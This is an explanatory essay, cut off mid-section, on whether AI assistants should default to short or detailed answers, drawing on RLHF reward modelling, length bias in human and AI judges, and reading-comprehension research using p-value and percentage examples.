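# Should AI assistants give the short answers users want in the moment, or the depth they would want on reflection?

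## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer written requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of it and are then trained further to be useful in conversation. Almost any request has acceptable replies of very different lengths, and people seldom say which they want, so the assistant has to decide how much to tell them. Developers shape that behaviour largely with people's ratings of answers. A rating records what someone thought of an answer when they read it, but they may think differently a week later, after trying to use it.

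### Three answers to one question

Suppose someone asks an assistant what a p-value of 0.03 means. Researchers report a p-value with the result of a statistical test, and many fields by convention call a result "statistically significant" when the number is 0.05 or lower. The assistant could reply in one line:

> It means there is a 3% chance that the result is just luck.

This answer is common and wrong. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone is at work, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption. Specialists make such mistakes too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including clinicians, researchers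 and people who teach research methods, and found widespread misreadings in every group.

A correct answer need not be much longer:

If there were no real effect, a study like this one would still produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

The second answer is also short, at 25 words to the first answer's 13, so brevity was not the problem with the first. The second still leaves out a good deal. It holds only if every other assumption behind the test holds, for example that nobody picked this result for publication because its p-value was small. Greenland and colleagues doubt that any account of a p-value can be simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof at once.

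A longer answer could begin with the same correct sentence and continue:

> This does not show how likely the effect is to be real, because that also depends on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true. For example, researchers might test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and accept any result with a p-value of 0.05 or lower. Tests with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists) would find 80 of the 100 true ones. They would also wrongly pass 5% of the 900 false ones, or 45. Of the 125 significant results, 45, or 36%, would be false.

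*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) popularized the argument that many published findings are false. The figures above come from *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014), and a table makes them easier to check.

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect is real | 80 | 20 | 100 |
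| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The 5% error rate applies to the second row, where 45 of 900 tests go wrong. Readers of the scientific literature mostly see the significant results in the first column, of which 45 of 125 are false. In general, if a fraction q of the hypotheses are true, the false share of significant results is 0.05(1 − q) / [0.05(1 − q) + power × q].

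The false share then depends on q, which nobody knows. If half the hypotheses are true, it drops to 6%. In *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) objected that the alarming figure depends on assuming that scientists are right only a tenth of the time. If 55% of hypotheses are true, the false share is about 5%. Colquhoun sees no reason to expect genuine effects in half of all tests, and weaker tests raise the false share further. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, an article on the same problem in neuroscience, gives a false share of 60% when power falls to 30% and a tenth of the hypotheses are true.

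The 36% describes all results at or below the threshold taken together, so it doesn't apply to a single result with a known p-value, such as the 0.03 the person asked about. Colquhoun (2015), *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, estimates that one experiment with a p-value of 0.047 has a false-positive risk of at least 26%, under assumptions that Colquhoun considers reasonable. The longer answer can therefore correct one misreading but introduce another if the reader concludes from it that this particular finding has a 36% chance of being false.

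### Three people who might ask it

A student in a statistics course will soon meet other p-values and needs to know what they don't show, so the longer answer is probably the best of the three for this reader. Some evidence supports giving an explanation. Hefter (2026), in *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, tested 157 psychology students who had all taken an introductory course. Beforehand, 63% believed that a p-value lets one deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true. About half then read about 400 words explaining the usual errors, while the rest read an unrelated text. On a scale from −4 (confidently wrong) to +4 (confidently right), the average score of those who read the explanation rose from about 0.2 to 1.1, or to 1.5 if they had watched comic video clips first. The other students' average hardly changed. Hefter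 tested the students straight afterwards and did not compare the explanation with a short correct answer, so the experiment supports explaining over not explaining but doesn't show how long the explanation should be.

A journalist on deadline needs a sentence that won't need correcting later, and the short correct answer provides one. It would be worth adding a line to warn that a small p-value does not show that an effect is large or important. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) includes this point among the American Statistical Association's principles. If the journalist is still deciding whether to run the story, the 1,000 hypotheses become more useful, because they give a reason to look for a second study first.

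Two friends with a bet on whether 0.03 means a 3% chance of luck want a verdict. "No", followed by the short correct sentence, settles the bet, and the table would only delay it. The one-line answer would also end the argument, but it is incorrect, so the wrong friend would win.

All of these people can type the same seven words, and the assistant may have nothing else to go on. It then uses its default, which is what it does when the user has given no instruction on the point. A default has to serve a mixed group of people, and no single answer to the p-value question is best for all of them.

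An answer can go wrong when a person's *momentary preference* differs from their *reflective interest*. Their momentary preference is what they choose or rate highly when they read an answer. Their reflective interest is what they would endorse for themselves after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view, though philosophers disagree about what that thinking should involve. The two probably coincide for the friends with the bet. The student, tired and with an assignment due, may be glad of one line on Sunday night but wish on the day of the exam that there had been more. A reader may also admire a long answer because it seems thorough, then later find that only two sentences were useful.

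### How ratings become behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to give the kind of answers people prefer when they compare answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which now also includes training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Before RLHF, developers train the model on many examples of requests with good replies, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise just continue the text.

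The developers then collect comparisons. A rater sees one request with two candidate answers, A and B, and marks the better one. Many raters do this for many requests.

From these choices the developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

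The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the differences stay the same. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

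The scores reflect which answer raters preferred, but not why. If 75 of 100 raters prefer the wrong one-line p-value answer to the correct sentence because it is easier to read, the formula puts the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. An answer that the same 75 raters chose for its accuracy would have the same lead.

In the last step the developers optimize the assistant against the score. The assistant produces answers to a range of requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, since an assistant under this pressure can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the quantity to maximize as

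r(answer) − λ × D_KL(new model, starting model)

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have shifted, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer methods do without a separate reward model and learn from the comparisons directly, but they rely on the same kind of judgement.

In this standard form, the score depends only on the request and the answer, not on who is asking. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the short correct answer and 40 prefer the long one, training favours the short one for the student as much as for the friends with the bet. Lambert similarly observes that these models learn the average preference of many raters, which not every user shares.

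The rater also judges an answer after reading it, before the user has put it to use in an exam or a printed article. Often the rater is a paid worker with no exam or article ahead. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on assistants and long-term well-being, describes today's standard of success as whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. *RLHS* (2025) raises a similar complaint and proposes *hindsight feedback*, a rating given after the consequences of an answer are known or simulated. RLHF in its usual form therefore measures momentary preference. It tracks reflective interest only as far as the two agree, and the ratings cannot show how often they do.

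### What people reward, what is good for them, and who decides

Choosing between the short answers users want in the moment and the depth they would want on reflection involves three questions, and evidence on one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Which answers users reward is an empirical question. Lambert reports that average users often like longer answers, so the usual framing may be wrong to assume that they reward short ones. Singhal and colleagues found strong *length bias* in reward models, a tendency to score answers by their length independently of their quality.

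What is good for users is harder to observe. It concerns their *well-being*, meaning how well their lives go for them, which may or may not consist in getting what they prefer. An experiment can establish whether readers of the long answer understand p-values better a month later, but not whether that understanding was worth ten minutes of their evening, which depends on what else they cared about. Anderson and colleagues argue for long-term aims chiefly where people seek help with relationships, habits and hard decisions, and they accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for summarization, coding, retrieval and many other productivity tasks. The p-value question is hard to place in either group, because the same wording is a retrieval request for the friends and part of an education for the student.

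Answering the first two questions does not settle who should decide. Even if the long answer is better for the student, an assistant should not necessarily insist on it when the student asked for one line. Insisting would be *paternalism*, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Anderson and colleagues compare a good adviser to a parent who refuses some requests for candy. The comparison fits adult users poorly, but they propose something milder, an optional mode that users select and can overrule.

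They also concede that optional modes do not remove the problem, because defaults and labels steer people too. In the p-value case, for example, a student can ask for more after the short correct answer or stop reading the long one. But a student who is told that 0.03 means "a 3% chance of luck" has what looks like a complete answer and no particular reason to ask further.

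## Length, completeness and depth are different things

When people call an answer "short" or "detailed", they can mean several things at once. *Length* is the number of words or tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes) in the answer. *Completeness* is whether the answer includes everything the person needs. *Depth* is how far it gives the reasons, conditions and connections that let a reader apply it to new cases. *Difficulty* is how much effort and prior knowledge a reader needs to follow it. Length is by far the easiest to measure, because a program can count words but can't as easily tell what a particular person needed to know.

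### One question, five answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "My shares rose 20% and then fell 20%. Am I back where I started?" The following answers are all correct.

| Answer | Words | Gives the size of the loss | Helps with other percentages | Needs algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. You are now 4% below where you started. | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| No. The fall was 20% of a larger amount. | 9 | No | Yes | No |
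| That's a great question, and it trips up a lot of investors. Percentages can be surprisingly tricky, so it's well worth checking. The short answer is no, you are not back where you started. You are now 4% below where you started. | 42 | Yes | No | No |
| No. You lose 20% of 20%, which is 4%, and the same rule works for any percentage. | 17 | Yes | Yes | No |
| No. (1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r², so you lose r², which is 4%. | 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

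The two nine-word answers differ in depth. Someone who learns that the fall was 20% of a larger amount can work out that a 50% rise and a 50% fall would also lose money. Someone told only that the loss is 4% can't work that out, but they have the figure, which the deeper answer leaves out. The 42-word answer contains the 4% answer in full and adds nothing useful to it. The two 17-word answers give the same rule, but a reader who has forgotten school algebra will get stuck only on the one written as a formula.

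Completeness also depends on what the person is going to do. "No" is a complete answer for someone who only wants to know whether they have broken even, but someone about to sell also needs to know about fees and tax, which even the general rule leaves out. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper from Meta and New York University, makes a similar point about length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on context such as whether the person is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop.

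In one example from the same paper, length and usefulness change together. Someone asks for help improving their handwriting. With a limit of 20 words, the model replies only that it would be happy to help. With a limit of 40 words, it tells the person to practise regularly, watch their posture and grip, and use guidelines or a light box. With no limit, it writes more than 400 words. The 20 or so words added in the second reply contain most of what a beginner could act on that day. The shortest reply is useless, although an even shorter one ("Practise daily, slowly, on lined paper") would have been some use.

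### Saying enough and no more

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known statement of the norm for how much to say in ordinary conversation in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purposes of the exchange require, and no more. He was less sure about the "no more" part, because saying too much may only waste time. But he also noted that excess information can raise side issues, and that listeners may be misled into thinking there must be some point to it.

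Listeners use the maxim to infer things that speakers haven't said. In one of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday in France and wants to visit a friend, C. A asks B where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." A needs the name of a town and would normally expect B to give it, so A concludes that B doesn't know it.

Readers can draw the same kind of conclusion from what an assistant leaves out. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and gets a plain "Yes", they will probably assume the answer doesn't change with the dose, because a pharmacist who knew it did would have said so. For the same reason, the wrong one-line answer about the p-value gives the student no reason to ask further. Likewise, a reader who gets six paragraphs may assume the question needed six.

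Such conclusions are reasonable when the speaker has chosen how much to say with the listener's needs in mind. But if raters liked long answers during training, an assistant may write long answers whether or not the reader needs them, and the reader has no way to tell whether an answer is long for that reason.

### What people remember from summaries and from full chapters

Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, summarized the main points of chapters from college textbooks in several fields. People who studied the summaries did better on later tests than people who studied the chapters, including tests a week later and between 6 and 12 months later. They did better on questions taken directly from the text and on questions that required them to combine facts. They were also better at learning new, related material afterwards. Underlining the main points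 in the full chapters didn't close the gap.

Both groups had the same total time, so the summary readers could spend longer on each main point, which might explain why they remembered those points better. Reder and Anderson tested this in a second paper, *Effects of Spacing and Embellishment on Memory for the Main Points of a Text* (1982), and found that details still harmed memory for the main points when readers had equal time for those points in both versions.

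Daley and Rawson (2018), in *Elaborations in Expository Text Impose a Substantial Time Cost*, pointed out that the summaries in the 1980 experiments worded the main points differently from the chapters, so clearer wording might have produced some of the advantage. They therefore made their short versions from the textbooks' own sentences. They asked five graduate students and professors which sentences in a passage conveyed a main idea, kept the 12 with the most agreement, and added little more than transitions. This cut a 1,078-word passage about memory to 185 words. Students then read either the full or the short version at their own pace and took tests two days later.

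In the second of their three experiments, students spent an average of 7.6 minutes on the full passage and 3.5 minutes on the short one, and remembered the main ideas about equally well. Over all three experiments, the difference was −0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.17. Students learned from both versions, recalling 32% of the main ideas on average, compared with 18% for students who had read neither. This is a weaker result than Reder and Anderson's, because the details didn't harm memory for the main ideas. They didn't improve it either, though, and they roughly doubled the reading time.

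One of Daley and Rawson's smaller findings is particularly relevant to AI answers, because people can usually reread them. A separate group took the memory test with the text in front of them. Those with the short version scored 86% and those with the full version scored 73%, although both versions contained every main idea. Some of the students with the full passage evidently had trouble finding the sentence they needed.

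The evidence is less clear on depth. Daley and Rawson's comprehension test came closer to measuring whether students could use a main idea rather than just remember it. In their third experiment, students read on paper and could take notes, and those with the full passage scored about half a standard deviation higher. Across all three experiments the advantage was smaller, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the interval (−0.05 to 0.46) included zero. The test was also short and not very reliable. So the details may have helped understanding a little, and the experiments can't rule out a useful effect.

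The passages were also better than many real ones, because Daley and Rawson had first removed what researchers call *seductive details*, which are interesting but irrelevant to the point. In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage*, Harp and Mayer (1998) added such details, including stories of people struck by lightning, to a lesson on how lightning forms. Students who read the version with the additions recalled less of the explanation and were worse at using it to solve problems. The additions did more harm at the beginning of the lesson than at the end. In *Keep It Coherent*, Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) combined 58 studies and estimated an average loss of about a third of a standard deviation, which would place the average reader of a text with such details at about the 37th percentile of people who read it without them.

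An assistant that opens with an anecdote or a fun fact may therefore waste the reader's time and also set them thinking about the wrong thing before the explanation begins. None of these findings is evidence against using examples that illustrate the main point, such as the worked figures in a statistics answer, which are part of the explanation.

### Why the same explanation can help one reader and hinder another

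An explanation can also be relevant but wrong for its reader. Research on *text coherence* shows how this could happen. A text is coherent when readers can easily connect one sentence to the next and see how each part serves the whole. Writers can make a text more coherent by replacing "it" with the name of the thing, defining terms, adding headings and stating links they had left readers to infer.

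Making a text more complete can take very few words. In *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) rewrote summaries of *Star Trek* episodes so that newcomers could follow them. They added, for example, that Deanna Troi is the ship's counselor and a telepath, and that she and the first officer used to be lovers. These fuller versions averaged 384 words and the others 350. A newcomer would find the fuller text much easier, but a fan would learn nothing from the additions.

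In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) tested how well school students learned from different versions of a science text, some with the links between ideas spelled out and some with gaps. They distinguished a reader's *textbase*, which is a memory of what the text said, from a *situation model*, which combines that memory with what the reader already knew. Readers draw on the situation model to solve new problems. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller text, but those who already knew a good deal did better on tests of the situation model when the text had gaps.

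McNamara and colleagues' explanation is that a knowledgeable reader has to work out missing links from memory, and so connects the new material to what they already know. If the text supplies every link, the same reader can finish it without making those connections. A reader without the background can't work out the missing links and so can't follow the text.

The evidence for this idea is uneven. Long and colleagues reviewed this work and found three patterns in tests of the situation model. Sometimes coherence made no difference. Sometimes gaps helped knowledgeable readers and did not affect the others. In the 1996 study, gaps helped knowledgeable readers but harmed the others. A later paper, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, reports preliminary analyses in which prior knowledge had robust effects on comprehension and coherence had no overall effect. One group could still have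 gained while another lost. Even so, it would be unwise to leave gaps in an answer in the hope that an expert will benefit from filling them.

Research on teaching methods more firmly supports the broader claim that the right amount of help depends on what people already know. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) used the term *expertise reversal effect* for the finding that guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful as they learn more. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A worked solution leaves a beginner with less to keep track of, but an expert has to read it and check it against a method they already have, which adds work.

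Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues of 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support, by about half a standard deviation, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with less support. "Support" in these studies covers many things besides the length of an explanation, such as worked examples and step-by-step guidance, so the result doesn't measure how much a longer answer helps.

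*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment closer to the case of an assistant deciding whether to add an explanation. In it, 93 students learned about statistical data analysis. Some became the experiment's "experts" by first reading an introduction with extra examples and illustrations, while the rest read a plainer one. Students in both groups then used a computer program either with or without added explanations. The explanations had opposite effects on the two groups when they were tested on applying what they had learned to new problems, but a test of retention showed no such reversal.

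The experiment was small, with 93 students divided among four conditions, and its experts had only read a better introduction. That small difference in knowledge makes the result more interesting, because an assistant creates differences of this size within a single conversation. If it explained standard deviations clearly three messages ago, the person now knows a little more, and a second full explanation may get in the way.

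Together, these studies suggest that added explanation is most likely to help when it supplies a connection the reader needs and could not have made alone. The person with the shares, for example, may never have considered what the second 20% was a percentage of. Added explanation is likely to hurt when the reader already has that connection, or when the addition is only loosely related to the question and makes the main point harder to find. An assistant can't always tell which readers need the explanation, because a beginner and an accountant might ask about the shares in the same words. Sometimes it can tell from the wording. Someone who asks whether the loss is "just the r-squared term" doesn't need a basic explanation of percentages.

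### What short answers lose

Reder and Anderson wrote their own summaries and presumably got them right. People who ask an assistant for a summary rely on the model to select what to keep, and it may leave out the words that made a claim true.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, written by ten models, for three ways a summary can claim more than its source. It can drop a quantity or a limit on who the finding applies to, turn a past result into a present-tense fact, or turn a description into a recommendation. For example, suppose a paper reports that a treatment reduced pain in 60% of the adults in a trial. "The treatment reduces pain in adults" drops the percentage and changes the tense, and "Doctors should offer the treatment" turns the result into a recommendation.

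Most of the models broadened their sources' claims. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. When Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models. The difference in probability was smaller. If 20% of the human summaries had contained a broad claim, for instance, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

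The human writers in the comparison also had to leave things out of their summaries, but they kept the qualifications more often. A short summary leaves less room for qualifying words, but a writer can choose to cut something else.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes a study in which models prompted for accuracy were about twice as likely to overgeneralize as models asked for a simple summary. The models are now well over a year old, so their error rates may not match those of today's assistants. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones, so there is no reason to assume that overgeneralization went away by itself.

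One could object that many of these "errors" are harmless. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. "The treatment reduces pain" may be enough for someone deciding which of 40 papers to read, because they will see the qualifications when they open the paper, but someone deciding whether to take the treatment probably won't open it. The same omission can therefore make a summary incomplete for one reader and not for another.

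How readers interpret an unqualified claim also matters. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) studied *generics*, which are statements about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople took these statements to apply more widely than most scientists did, and language models took them to apply more widely still. A scientist might write a generic as shorthand for colleagues who know its limits. When a model repeats it to a layperson, the layperson takes it to apply more widely than the scientist meant.

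Short answers can also go wrong when the question contains a mistake. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, ran its Phare benchmark on language models in 2025 and found that most made more factual errors when told to be brief. In the worst cases, their resistance to making things up fell by 20%. Giskard attributes this to the space needed to correct a false assumption. A model asked to say briefly why Japan won the Second World War can either answer the question as put or use its few words to reject the premise.

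This explanation is plausible for complicated misconceptions, but it doesn't fit Giskard's own example very well, because the correction "Japan lost" is only two words long. In such a case, the model more likely treats "briefly" as a reason to go along with the question. If so, a clearer instruction, such as "Answer briefly, but correct any mistake in the question first," might help more than a higher word limit.

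More recently, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Meta's Llama model, with about 3 billion parameters, to write less. They used a reward model to score its answers, subtracted a fixed penalty for every 100 tokens, and ran the training with penalties of 0, 4 and 8.

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence in them, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test in which it has to write its own answers to factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. When Lamparth and colleagues trained the model without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not the training in general. The experiment used one small model, and a larger one might be less affected. Still, the result is a reason for developers not to assume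 that they can shorten answers without changing anything else, since measuring only word count would have missed the changes in confidence and accuracy.

### What long answers hide

A long answer has room for the conditions and exceptions that a short one may leave out, and readers can skip what they don't need. But length also affects how far readers trust an answer, so a longer answer is not necessarily safer.

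In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to factual questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. When the researchers varied the explanations, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more likely to be correct. The extra length also did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

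Explanations may still help people who know the subject check an answer. A doctor reading a long explanation of a diagnosis might spot a faulty step that a one-line answer would have left out. But the finding concerns people who can't easily evaluate what they read, because most participants in such an experiment don't know the subject and have little to check an explanation against. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer is usually in the same position.

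Models may write more when they know less, which would make length even more misleading to such readers. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models for concise answers to questions that tested knowledge and reasoning, and counted how often an answer could have been shortened without losing information. About half of GPT-4's answers were wordy in this sense. On all five sets of questions, the models were more uncertain when they gave wordy answers. Wordy answers also tended to be less accurate, by as much as 28 percentage points on a set of questions about research papers.

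Zhang and colleagues compare this to a person who isn't sure of the answer and keeps talking in the hope that some part of it will be right. The wordiness need not have caused the mistakes, since hard questions could easily produce both. But models in these experiments wrote more when they were less sure, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants trusted longer answers more. If both tendencies hold in ordinary use, people will put extra trust in some of the least reliable answers.

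The two studies can be combined only to a limited extent, because Zhang and colleagues studied answers that should have been a few words long, where even one extra sentence counts as wordy, while Steyvers and colleagues varied whole explanations. The models in both studies are also old. But neither result supports the idea that a long answer is the cautious choice. When a model is unsure, a short statement such as "I'm not certain of this" can be more informative than three more paragraphs.

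### Short answers with depth

Length and depth are separate enough that an assistant can look for a short answer with some depth before it decides how long the answer should be. People often present the choice as one between a short answer and a deep one, and depth very often does take more time to read. Nobody can explain in one sentence how a statistical test works to someone who has never seen one, and a student who needs to use the idea in an exam will have to read more than friends who are settling a bet.

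One way to do this is to identify the mistake the person is most likely to make with the short answer and add a few words to prevent it. In the shares example, the likely mistake is to think that equal percentages cancel out. "The fall was 20% of a larger amount" corrects it in eight words, and the same correction will help the person the next time a shop raises a price before a sale.

A few extra words can also complete an unqualified scientific claim. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" might mislead someone deciding whether to take statins if the trials enrolled people at much higher risk than they are. "Statins reduced cardiovascular events in people at high risk" is five words longer, and a reader who sees it can ask a doctor whether they are at high risk too. A page on how statins work, their side effects and the history of the trials could easily leave out that qualification, or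 mention it so late that a tired reader would miss it.

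## What people reward when they judge answers

When researchers ask people to choose between two answers, people usually choose the longer one. This conflicts with the common assumption that users of AI assistants want short answers, though how much depends on who is choosing and what they need the answer for.

### Four kinds of feedback

Developers can learn what people think of an answer from four main signals.

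| Signal | Who gives it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A worker hired to compare two answers | Which answer seems better, for any request the developer picks | Whether the answer would help someone who had the problem |
| Public vote | A visitor to a site that sets two anonymous chatbots against each other | Which answer to their own question they prefer | Whether both answers were too long |
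| Thumbs up or down | A user of a product, about a single answer | Whether the answer pleased or annoyed them enough to click | Why they clicked, and what everyone else thought |
| Behaviour | Any user, without having to say anything | Whether people read on, ask again or leave | Why they did so |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and data on users' behaviour come from people using a product for their own purposes, but they are hard to interpret. A thumbs-down on a 400-word answer could mean that it was too long, wrong or rude. Someone who asks a follow-up question may be interested or may not have got what they needed from the first answer, and someone who leaves may be satisfied or fed up.

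Arena, the company that runs the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. In June 2026 it also began ranking AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) by what users did, such as downloading a file or trying again. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score well, and avoiding mistakes did not raise a model's score. Arena changed the score in September.

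### How often the longer answer wins

The training data for *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* included 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked. People preferred the longer answer in 1,894 pairs and the shorter one in 1,083. In the other 223, the lengths were within ten words of each other. If those 223 are excluded, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers in several public datasets. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged the answers in two of them.

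| Dataset | Judge | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | People | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments typically favour length more than people's do. AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to 805 requests with reference answers, fits that conclusion, but UltraFeedback doesn't. The researchers suggest that UltraFeedback's gap is smaller because GPT-4 had to score specific qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, rather than just choose the better answer. If so, the instructions to a judge may matter as much as whether the judge is a person. The datasets also contain different requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

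The effect can be much larger when the answers differ more in length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally shows users two anonymous answers mid-conversation and asks which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gaps that size probably arise mostly when someone asks for a story or a program, or when one model barely answers, so these results are weak evidence about a choice between 100 words and 200.

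None of these figures proves length bias, because the longer answers may have been better. Researchers can test for the bias by padding an answer without improving it. They have mostly run this test on AI judges, which developers often use because they are cheaper than people.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and then judge them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But long answers lost when they repeated the same text three times or were full of unrelated detail, so GPT-4 was rewarding added information more than added words. A prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%.

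A reader may not need the added information, though. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer with more than 500 words of reasoning, while people preferred one less than half as long.

AI judges also differ in how they treat length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the correct verdict was a tie. Each model's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

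| Judge | Score on padded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six out of 50 pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers. The scores for Llama and Gemini are harder to attribute to chance. When Soumik cut an answer off partway, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the models that didn't reward padding could detect a missing ending. Formatting affected most judges more than length did. Four of the five strongly preferred text with headings, bold type and lists to plain prose with the same content, while two human annotators only slightly preferred the formatted version.

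Reward models can also be biased toward concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, where each had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. An older model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy but only 50% when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them scored 85% on concise solutions and 71% on wordy ones.

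### Some questions call for more

An average preference for longer answers could hide large differences between questions. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how long an answer people want depends on the question. For example, they say people who write "Explain to me like I'm five" typically prefer a longer answer, while people who ask what gives garlic its spice prefer a direct one.

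Bu and colleagues labeled a question "length-sensitive" if the rater had chosen the longer answer and "length-neutral" if the rater had chosen the shorter one. Each label therefore reflects one choice between two answers and can't show that the question was the reason for it. The choice might instead reflect the rater's interests, since someone who likes chemistry might well want three paragraphs about garlic.

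Online forums about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice provide better evidence. The correlation between an answer's length and its ratings differed from one forum to another, and this comparison doesn't depend on the labels. It still can't separate length from quality, because people who write long answers about the law may also know more about it.

Bu and colleagues then built a reward model that decides from the question how much length should count:

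score = quality score + weight(question) × length score

They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with one that ignores length as far as possible. They tested how well each predicted which of two answers people had preferred in WebGPT, a public dataset of questions on many subjects.

| Reward model | Wrong when people chose the shorter answer | Wrong when people chose the longer answer | Correct overall |
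|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 19% | 62% |
| Ignores length | 39% | 45% | 58% |
| Weighs length by question | 47% | 30% | 63% |

The ordinary model mispredicts the choices of most people who preferred a short answer. Ignoring length improves the predictions for those people but makes the model less accurate overall, so length carries some information about what people want. Adjusting the weight given to length for each question recovers that information, although the overall gain over the ordinary model is only one percentage point.

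In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it stopped applying its usual style correction to the default search ranking.

### Separating length from quality

That correction is a form of regression. It adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(quality difference + β × length difference)

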